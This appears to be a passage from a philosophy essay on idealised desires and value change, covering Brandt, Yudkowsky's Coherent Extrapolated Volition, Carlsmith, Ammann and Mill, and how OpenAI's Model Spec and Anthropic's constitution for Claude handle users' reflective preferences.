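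The treatment is supposed to undo bad learning. A girl who has disliked dogs ever since one bit her may lose the dislike by reminding herself how the dog in front of her differs from the one that bit her. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* describes other desires that Brandt thought might change when a person considers the facts. Some rest on false beliefs, some come from misleading advertising or cultural bias rather than experience, and some from severe deprivation in childhood.

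Suppose advertisements have taught a woman to want an expensive handbag. She sees owning one as part of being successful, and she would want it even if nobody saw her carry it. Whenever she is tempted, she pictures the almost identical bag that costs a tenth as much, the agency that photographed this one beside an actress she admires, and the last such purchase, now forgotten in her wardrobe. If the desire would fade after she had done this enough times, Brandt counts it as irrational.

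But Piper doubts that reflecting on a desire's origins would usually remove it. Someone who longs for wealth because she grew up poor may remember her childhood and want wealth even more. Brandt accepted that some desires resist the treatment because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving would then be rational if it survived the loss of his job, family and friends, even if he clearly understood that drinking had caused these losses.

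This is awkward for anyone worried about manipulation, because it gives an advantage to manipulators who start early. A company that advertises to four-year-olds may produce desires that pass Brandt's test, even though the desires it produces by advertising to their parents fail. Christman's test, which is whether someone would disown a value on learning how she got it, does better here. The woman might disown her longing for the bag even though the longing never went away.

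Sennett suggests a third category for desires that facts don't affect. Only desires that the facts create or strengthen would then be rational, so merely surviving the treatment would not count in a desire's favour. The drawback is that a mother's love for her children might fall into the same category as the craving for the bag, if facts affect neither.

### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended idealisation to everyone at once. He asked what goal programmers should give an extremely powerful AI if they knew how to give it one. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He didn't want the programmers to write down their favourite moral principles instead, because they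 might have the wrong ones.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve because he hates him, but he justifies it with a made-up claim that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from what Fred would want. Brandt removes desires that a person would lose on learning the facts, but Yudkowsky also removes some that the person would rather not have.

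The further the AI extrapolates, the less people will recognise the result. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to someone's present self, *spread* for how unpredictable the wish is, and *muddle* for how far it contradicts itself. He thinks distant wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose our remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

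The woman's desire for the handbag might be less likely to survive this procedure than Brandt's. Even if the facts don't weaken her desire, she may wish she didn't care about such things. She might also lose interest after growing up further with other people who had lost interest too. And if part of what she wants is to own something that most people can't have, her wish conflicts with the same wish in everyone else, so it could drop out of the combined result even if it survived in each person separately.

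Yudkowsky intended all this only as a starting point. The AI would first ask what procedure people would want it to follow, and might replace the original one entirely, which a freeze would prevent.

In his best argument for the proposal, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and sincerely fear that they will ruin the future of Islam by mistake. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew in the same position to do. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, but he might agree not to trust his present opinions and to work out what he and everyone else would want with more knowledge and thought. The programmers then see that they should take this advice themselves. Yudkowsky says he tries to follow the advice he would give them.

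The planter of 1800 and a supporter of freezing values today could not recommend each other's freeze, but both could recommend protecting reflection, which is a real advantage. However, each may agree only because he expects reflection to prove him right. If they could see the result in advance, at least one might withdraw his support.

Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge" who would see the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. But he worried that this would give the past a veto over the future. Many abolitionists of 1800, if shown the America of 2000, would have recoiled from interracial marriage and perhaps wondered whether abolition was a good idea. A judge would give present values back some of the control that the procedure was supposed to take from them, but without one, people have to trust an unchecked result that could be terrible. Yudkowsky admits that if only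 a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the others might vote to allow torture. He would not rule this out in advance, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values.

### Which kind of reflection?

Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of her would value. But he argues that this view doesn't supply a single authoritative standard, because different ways of idealising a person give different results. If a robot had "make paperclips" written in a part of its program that fixes its goals, you could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. Idealisation is supposed to turn a human being's tangle of desires, habits and beliefs into a consistent set of values, but there is no separate statement of the person's goals to check the result against.

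Suppose an altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, as it does its other readers. The book contains no false claims or bad logic. She ends up an egoist only if her careful reflection includes reading it. Afterward she would say it had opened her eyes, but her present self might call it brainwashing.

She could insist on knowing everything, novels included, because she would then have nothing left to learn. But the order in which she learned things might matter. If she read the egoist novel before spending a year in a hospice, she might see the nurses as fools, but if she read it after that year, it might not sway her at all. A mind that could hold all the facts at once might also be too alien to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain and says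 it would be a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone mad.

More information also doesn't settle conflicts between values. An anti-realist already thinks that the facts she knows don't determine what she should want for its own sake, and learning the rest won't change this. She may understand perfectly what loyalty to her brother and fairness to strangers would each involve and still be torn between them.

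She might let people's own views about how to reflect decide the matter. But people are often torn about that too, and some would choose to stop thinking as soon as they felt sure. They also sometimes change their minds about a method when they see its conclusions. Someone who admires simple moral theories may reconsider on learning that the simplest one would require giving up friendship.

Asking how Elsa would want to reflect after reflecting properly is circular, like asking a committee to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Her eventual approval of a procedure also does little to justify it, since the cult that made her love jazz could presumably have made her love its methods too.

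Carlsmith concludes that no way of idealising someone has authority over her unless she chooses to give it that authority.

### The standards have a history too

The no-pristine-baseline objection applies to these choices as well. People learn from parents, teachers and books to trust a calm judgement over an angry one, or to worry when their principles conflict. If Schulz and colleagues are right, even the wish to think for oneself may owe something to the medieval Church's bans on marriage between relatives. Anyone who examines these standards has to use some of them to do it. If an unendorsed origin disqualifies a value, it also disqualifies the standards of good reflection.

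Brandt tried to avoid this by using only facts and logic. Piper replies in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that using Brandt's method already means valuing thought over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. Piper doesn't object to this, because rational discussion is impossible without some such values. But it means the method isn't a neutral way to decide between a reflective person and someone who distrusts reflection.

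In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. Theorists typically idealise people by imagining them with full information, plenty of time and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that wanting to be judged under those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel their true preferences appear in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites research in which emotional decisions were sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones.

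Watching people's behaviour can't settle this either. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour alone. If a man promises to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette, he may value smoking more than he admits, or he may be failing to do what he values. A procedure that corrects his mistakes has to assume something about which of his actions are mistakes.

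When someone asked Yudkowsky about the wishes people would have once they were wise enough, he replied that the AI needs some way to tell what "wiser" means, and that asking what people would mean by the word if they were wiser would be circular. The AI can instead ask what they would mean if they knew more and thought faster, and then use the answer to ask again. Programmers still have to choose the first step. He concedes that handing the decision to humanity is also a decision, and that different first steps might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard.

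### Three ways to live with the regress

The choice of reflection procedure might not matter much if many procedures endorse the same values. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible idealised version of himself would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, even if those versions disagreed about other things. A value that survives both calm and passionate thought, alone and in company, doesn't depend on which of these ways of thinking we prefer. Kindness has a good chance of surviving them all, while the longing for a handbag probably doesn't. But if everyone who designs the procedures has had a similar education, agreement may only reflect that education.

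Some people argue that it is safe to hope that different reflection procedures will agree. If they do, you gain by following them, and if they don't, no result is better than another, so you lose nothing. Lukas Gloor, who writes on anti-realism, disagrees about the second case. Someone with no firm views may have little to lose, but a person devoted to relieving suffering could give up a goal she thinks is worth fighting for by following a procedure she barely understands.

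People can also improve their thinking a little at a time, without first deciding what perfect reflection would be. An exhausted person knows she should sleep before making a big decision. Readers of Carlsmith's essay suggest extending this to a series of small steps, in which people deal with the most obvious obstacles to clear thinking and then decide how to continue. At each step, they use their current standards to repair whichever of those standards seem worst. This is how people ordinarily correct a prejudice, and it doesn't require a pristine starting point.

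A series of small changes can end badly, though, even if the person approves each one. A woman might decide every year, for a sensible reason, to spend slightly less time with her friends, and have none left at sixty. At thirty she would have rejected that result. An early change can also affect which of her conflicting desires she uses to judge later changes. Piecemeal repair works best for faults that people can already recognise, such as tiredness, false beliefs and obvious unfairness.

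Carlsmith responds by accepting that some choices create a standard rather than follow one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and its values. He thinks people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, and give more weight to those that seem wise or kind, without having to obey any.

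This removes the need for a final judge, but the choice is still arbitrary in the sense that not every possible mind would accept it. That may not bother an individual deciding how to live. It is a bigger problem for a society that wants to permanently protect a particular kind of reflection, since other people might have chosen different advisers.

### Keeping people able to change

Protecting people's ability to change their minds avoids having to predict what they would finally value. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends free discussion by arguing that people in earlier ages were certain of many opinions that later generations found false or absurd, and that there is no reason to think the present age is different. People should act on their best current views but leave room to discover that they were wrong.

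The argument is strong for factual beliefs, but an anti-realist has to be careful in applying it to values. Every age judges its ancestors by its own standards, so the fact that later ages disapproved of earlier ones is not evidence that the earlier ones were wrong. Mill's argument needs cases in which people were wrong by standards they already accepted. There are many, such as the slaveholders who claimed to value justice and relied on convenient fictions. These cases give an anti-realist some reason to expect that she has similar faults, and to want somebody to be able to point them out.

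Ammann argues that preventing legitimate changes of value, those that people direct for themselves, can itself be a harm. Suppose the authorities had banned Daniel, who found jazz boring but wanted to understand it, from going to concerts. They would not have deprived him of any music he liked, but they would have stopped him from coming to love jazz. A society that routinely did this would be authoritarian. Ammann appeals to freedom from arbitrary power and the freedom to shape one's own life. She also borrows John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. She thinks they would protect everyone's freedom to develop new values, since any of them might need it.

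She also describes how people can lose that freedom without anybody banning anything, through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When a school measures success by average grades, pupils and teachers pay more attention to what the grades capture and less to curiosity or wisdom, and they become less likely to notice what the grades leave out. Ammann expects AI to make this worse. A human recruiter reading applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI system that ranks candidates by the firm's existing criteria will pass over that candidate more reliably, so the firm is less likely to learn that its criteria are poor.

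This is a problem for freezing values too, because somebody has to specify what to freeze. Yudkowsky similarly argues against relying on a list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and even if programmers could transfer ten of them perfectly, people would lose everything the rest made them care about. A freeze could avoid some of this by preserving a working mind instead of a list, as "AGI and Lock-in" allows. But that mind would also have learned to notice some things and ignore others.

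One reader of Ammann's essay rejects the idea of protecting value change, arguing that what people care about for its own sake is, by definition, what they don't want to lose. The reader accepts that views about how to organise society should change, but only because they are means to something else. If people do want some of their values to develop, the reader argues, their ultimate values must include a wish about how that should happen, and this wish should never change.

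The reply is consistent, and it exposes a real difficulty, because anyone who wants to protect good ways of changing one's mind, whatever else happens, is proposing to keep at least one value fixed. But the reader admits that people are confused about their values and don't clearly separate means from ends. Before he went to the concerts, Daniel couldn't have said whether he wanted jazz for its own sake or for some other pleasure. If people froze their ultimate values before working out what they were, they would probably freeze some of the confusion too.

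### Is this just another present value?

Reflection is itself a present value, and many people don't share it. A father who believes that doubt endangers his daughter's soul will not regard her freedom to question his religion as neutral. Protecting that freedom means taking her side, or at least keeping open a choice he wants to close.

Still, a commitment to protecting reflection rules out fewer futures than a commitment to a particular way of life. Freezing either today's liberal values or traditional Catholic ones would prevent anyone from later adopting the other. People who can examine and change their values could become liberals or traditional Catholics, but also monks, libertarians or devoted collectors of handbags.

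How thin a standard for good reflection is depends on what people count as "changing one's mind well". Banning drugging, deception and threats excludes very little that anyone would openly defend. Requiring everybody to reach consistent views through calm argument would exclude much more, including many religious conversions and most changes of mind that come from falling in love. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a meta-preference about which preferences to have from a preference about how one's preferences change. For example, a man might want to love opera, but only if he comes to love it by listening to it and not by taking a pill. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Carlsmith similarly asks why a desire should win just because it is about other desires.

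Anyone who wants to protect open reflection also has to decide what happens if people reflect and choose to stop. Letting them stop could lead to the kind of lock-in the protection was meant to prevent, but forbidding it would make one value of the present generation permanent. Mill faced a similar question about people who sell themselves into slavery, and argued that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free not to be free.

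One could instead distinguish giving up reflection for oneself from giving it up for others. A rule could allow a nun to take a vow of obedience, which limits some of her own choices, but prohibit a generation from forbidding all later people to question its values, because those people haven't agreed to the ban. The rule still relies on caring about what later people would want, as many present people do. It would not persuade the planter, but it would require much less of later people than adopting his values or anyone else's.

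### What two AI companies assume

Companies that build AI systems already have to make choices of this kind. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If models obeyed only the instructions that fitted OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

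An earlier version, which OpenAI described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set out a chain of command that ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. Developers and users could override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI set. The baseline here is mostly the user as she is now. If she asks for help finding the handbag, a model will ordinarily help her, however advertisers influenced her beforehand. But the limits apply to every user, however carefully she has thought about her request.

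The same version told models to help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. That suggests comparing the user's decision with the one she would have made if the model had not pushed her. Like the do-nothing baseline of Carroll and colleagues, this comparison leaves every earlier influence in place.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) says that whether it is good for someone to rely on the company's AI model, Claude, depends partly on whether she would endorse relying on it after reflection. A student who wants to learn to write might not endorse having Claude write all her essays, even though she asks it to every week. This standard looks beyond the user's present requests, but it idealises her only modestly. The reflection involved is closer to a student thinking honestly about her habits than to Carlsmith's galaxy-sized brain.

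Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude, which learned from human text, to reason with human concepts by default. That text includes Mill and Austen, but also propaganda and a century of advertisements. So Claude's standards for good reflection have the same sort of history as everyone else's, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have found a purer source.

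Neither company treats its document as final. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, and thezvi notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that Anthropic expects to revise the constitution. Being able to correct the rules is an advantage over freezing them. But the companies make the corrections, and a user who thinks a model is steering her badly can argue with it or stop using it but can't change the rules it follows for everyone else.
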